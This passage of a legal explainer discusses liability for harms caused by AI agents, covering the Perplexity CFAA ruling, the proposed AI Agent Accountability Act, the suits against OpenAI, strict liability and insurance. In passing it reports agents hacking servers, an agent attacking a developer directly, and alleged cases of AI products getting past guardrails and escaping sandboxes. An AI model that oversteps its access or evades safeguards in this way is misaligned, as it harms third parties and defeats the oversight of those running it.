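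The ruling protects a developer by attributing the access to the user, which could expose operators to claims. A shopper who starts the assistant, lets it use their account and can stop it is its operator. The court read the CFAA narrowly partly because it didn't want to make criminals of such people. But it said Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what claims Amazon might now bring against the users themselves.

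The court kept its decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. The result also depended on how Comet is built. If an agent runs on a rented server and contacts websites directly, without going through a user's browser, an operator who set up that server is the obvious candidate for the person who accessed the site.

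Operators can also lose under other laws. Ropes & Gray cites hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. The company won an important CFAA ruling in the same appeals court, but LinkedIn later won on breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. An operator could face a similar claim if its agent keeps using a site after the owner has forbidden it.

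### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, want to deal with the problem of intent by changing the CFAA. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes different rules for operators and developers:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
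- **Developers** would be liable, in criminal and civil law, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offence.

The important change for operators is that prosecutors would apparently no longer have to show that anyone meant to break in. Someone would have to run the agent deliberately, which is nearly always the case, and liability would then depend on recklessness. Software can't be reckless in the ordinary legal sense of consciously ignoring a serious risk, and Hawley attributes the recklessness to the person. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as writing that the bill would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in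 a reckless way".

On that reading, an operator who gave an agent unlimited command-line access, read about similar agents breaking into servers and ignored its alerts could be liable. Someone like Alice, who told her assistant to ask before doing anything serious, probably would not be. Developers would face a lower threshold for liability, since "had reason to know" covers those who should have realised but didn't.

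The bill is about hacking, so it would not help victims of false accusations or floods of bad code. Its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. On 9 November Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal and said no federal statute on liability for AI agents existed. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

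### The suits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law and its unfair competition law. LASST argues that OpenAI can't avoid the consequences of unsafe conduct by saying that an AI did it. OpenAI is contesting the suit. It points to the technical report it published, and says it slowed development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards.

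The ruling for Perplexity probably won't help OpenAI much, because OpenAI ran the agents itself and no customer's browser made the connection. California's law also covers people who cause an access, which sounds broader than the federal wording. But LASST still has to address the question of knowledge, and because the agents didn't enter its systems, it may have to show that it lost something itself. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue.

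Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His case is mostly about consumer protection. He wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable, and from offering it to minors in Florida. The complaint also alleges that AI developers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their products got past guardrails, escaped sandboxes or did similar things.

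Neither suit does much to clarify the liability of hobbyists. The Florida theory concerns what a company tells the public about a product it sells, and a hobbyist usually sells nothing. But naming Altman personally is a warning to people who run companies, because it suggests that officials won't always sue only the corporation. Both cases are at an early stage, and the allegations have not been proven.

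### Terms that pass the risk to the operator

Model providers try to settle who is liable by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

The provider's terms bind only the parties that agreed to them, so a stranger harmed by an agent can still sue the provider if they have a claim. The terms matter more when an operator who has paid the victim tries to recover some of the money from the provider, because the operator gave up that right by agreeing to them. The operator may also have promised to cover the provider's own losses.

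IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, the risk ends up with the user, who is often the party least able to understand or prevent it. A general warning that agents may behave unexpectedly does little to help a user choose precautions. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limits some disclaimers, but the group hadn't settled how much further the law should go. In the United States, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations" and separate sections on developer and deployer liability.

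A firm can sometimes negotiate better terms. A hobbyist can't, and should assume that the provider will not contribute anything.

### Should operators be liable without fault?

Many of these difficulties would disappear under strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. The law already applies it to some dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from 1868, a landowner had to pay after water burst from his reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine, although the landowner had not been negligent. Some members of IMDA's group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the escaping water, but others didn't want to class AI agents as dangerous things.

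Supporters mainly want victims to get compensation without years of argument about training data, software and prompts. They also expect companies that have to pay for every failure to build safer and more limited products.

Opponents object that nobody could predict how much firms would owe, because one agent's leak can affect people all over the world, whereas a reservoir floods only the land around it. Firms might avoid useful work because they could not bear an open-ended risk. Opponents also fear that users would be less careful if they didn't have to pay, and that developers would have less reason to invest in safeguards if those who did were treated the same as those who didn't.

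The objection about incentives depends on who pays. In the hypothetical Hand rule example, an agent's posts do $100 of expected harm a week. Reviewing them costs $30 and, if it prevents 80% of the harm, leaves $20 of expected harm.

| Rule | Operator's weekly cost without review | Operator's weekly cost with review | Harm left with strangers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $100 | $30 | $20 |
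| Strict liability on the operator | $100 | $50 | $0 |
| Strict liability on the developer only | $0 | $30 | $0 |

An operator who has to pay for harm will choose to review the agent's work under either of the first two rules. Even under strict liability, being careful saves the operator money because there is less harm to pay for. The third rule, which makes the developer pay, removes the operator's incentive to review unless the developer can recover the money from careless operators.

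Negligence and strict liability can lead an operator to different decisions about whether to run an agent at all. Suppose the agent is worth $40 a week to its operator. Under negligence, the operator would spend $30 on review, gain $10 and keep it running, while strangers lose $20. Under strict liability, the operator would also have to pay for that $20 loss, so they would lose $10 a week and switch the agent off. That is the better result here, because the agent's total cost of $50 a week is more than it is worth.

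The calculation assumes that the operator can pay. An operator with savings of $10,000 can't lose much more than that, so a million-dollar claim gives them little more reason to be careful than a $10,000 claim would. The calculation also assumes that the victim can find the operator, which strict liability doesn't make any easier.

#### The options in between

IMDA's paper lists several ways to limit strict liability. The law could apply it only to high-risk uses, only when businesses deal with consumers, or only up to a fixed sum. Liability could also stop one or two steps from the agent's act. In Alice's case, a one-step rule might cover the cloud provider that her assistant hacked but not the customers who later suffered identity theft. The law could also make one company pay the victim first and then recover shares from the others, although the group found it hard to say which company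 that should be.

Some of these limits would exclude the matplotlib case. Shambaugh wasn't a consumer of anything the operator sold, and few people would have called a bug-fixing agent high-risk. A one-step rule with a cap would cover him, because the agent attacked him directly.

The group also discussed legal presumptions, which shift the burden of proof but keep fault as the test. For example, if an operator can't produce a log showing that they reviewed a post, a court could presume that they didn't. This looks like the most promising option for small harms. It adds almost no work for careful operators, who should be keeping a log anyway, and victims don't have to search the operator's computer for evidence.

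The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to defective AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to developers and others who make or supply products, not to ordinary users, and it excludes free software supplied outside any commercial activity. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not most harm to reputation. Singapore has no equivalent for AI, and IMDA's group advised against adopting one without further study.

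American courts are moving towards product liability claims case by case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed parts of the suit to go ahead, including claims about the product's design, but it hasn't decided whether those claims are true.

### When everyone took care

If nobody was careless, negligence law leaves the loss with the victims, as in Alice's case. A contract can change who bears the loss among its parties, and strict liability would shift it to whoever was made liable by law.

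To decide who should bear such losses, IMDA's paper suggests asking whether those who benefit from an agent also bear its risks, how clearly those risks were disclosed, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent. By the first test, the volunteers who received the matplotlib agent's code had a strong case for not bearing the loss, since they had not asked for the code and gained nothing from it.

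Insurance could spread these losses, and IMDA lists it as a subject for further study, but it would not automatically compensate victims. Liability insurance pays when the policyholder is legally liable, so if the law requires fault and the operator took reasonable care, the policy would cover only the cost of defending the claim. The victim would need their own insurance. A cloud provider may well have a policy that covers a break-in, but a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to have one that covers lost time.

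Careless operators may also find gaps in their insurance. Home insurance in the United States typically covers accidental injury and property damage, but an agent is more likely to harm someone's reputation or finances. Defamation coverage is often an optional extra, business activities are usually excluded, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI. Before letting an agent write to strangers or spend money, an operator should describe it to their insurer and ask for written confirmation of what the policy covers.
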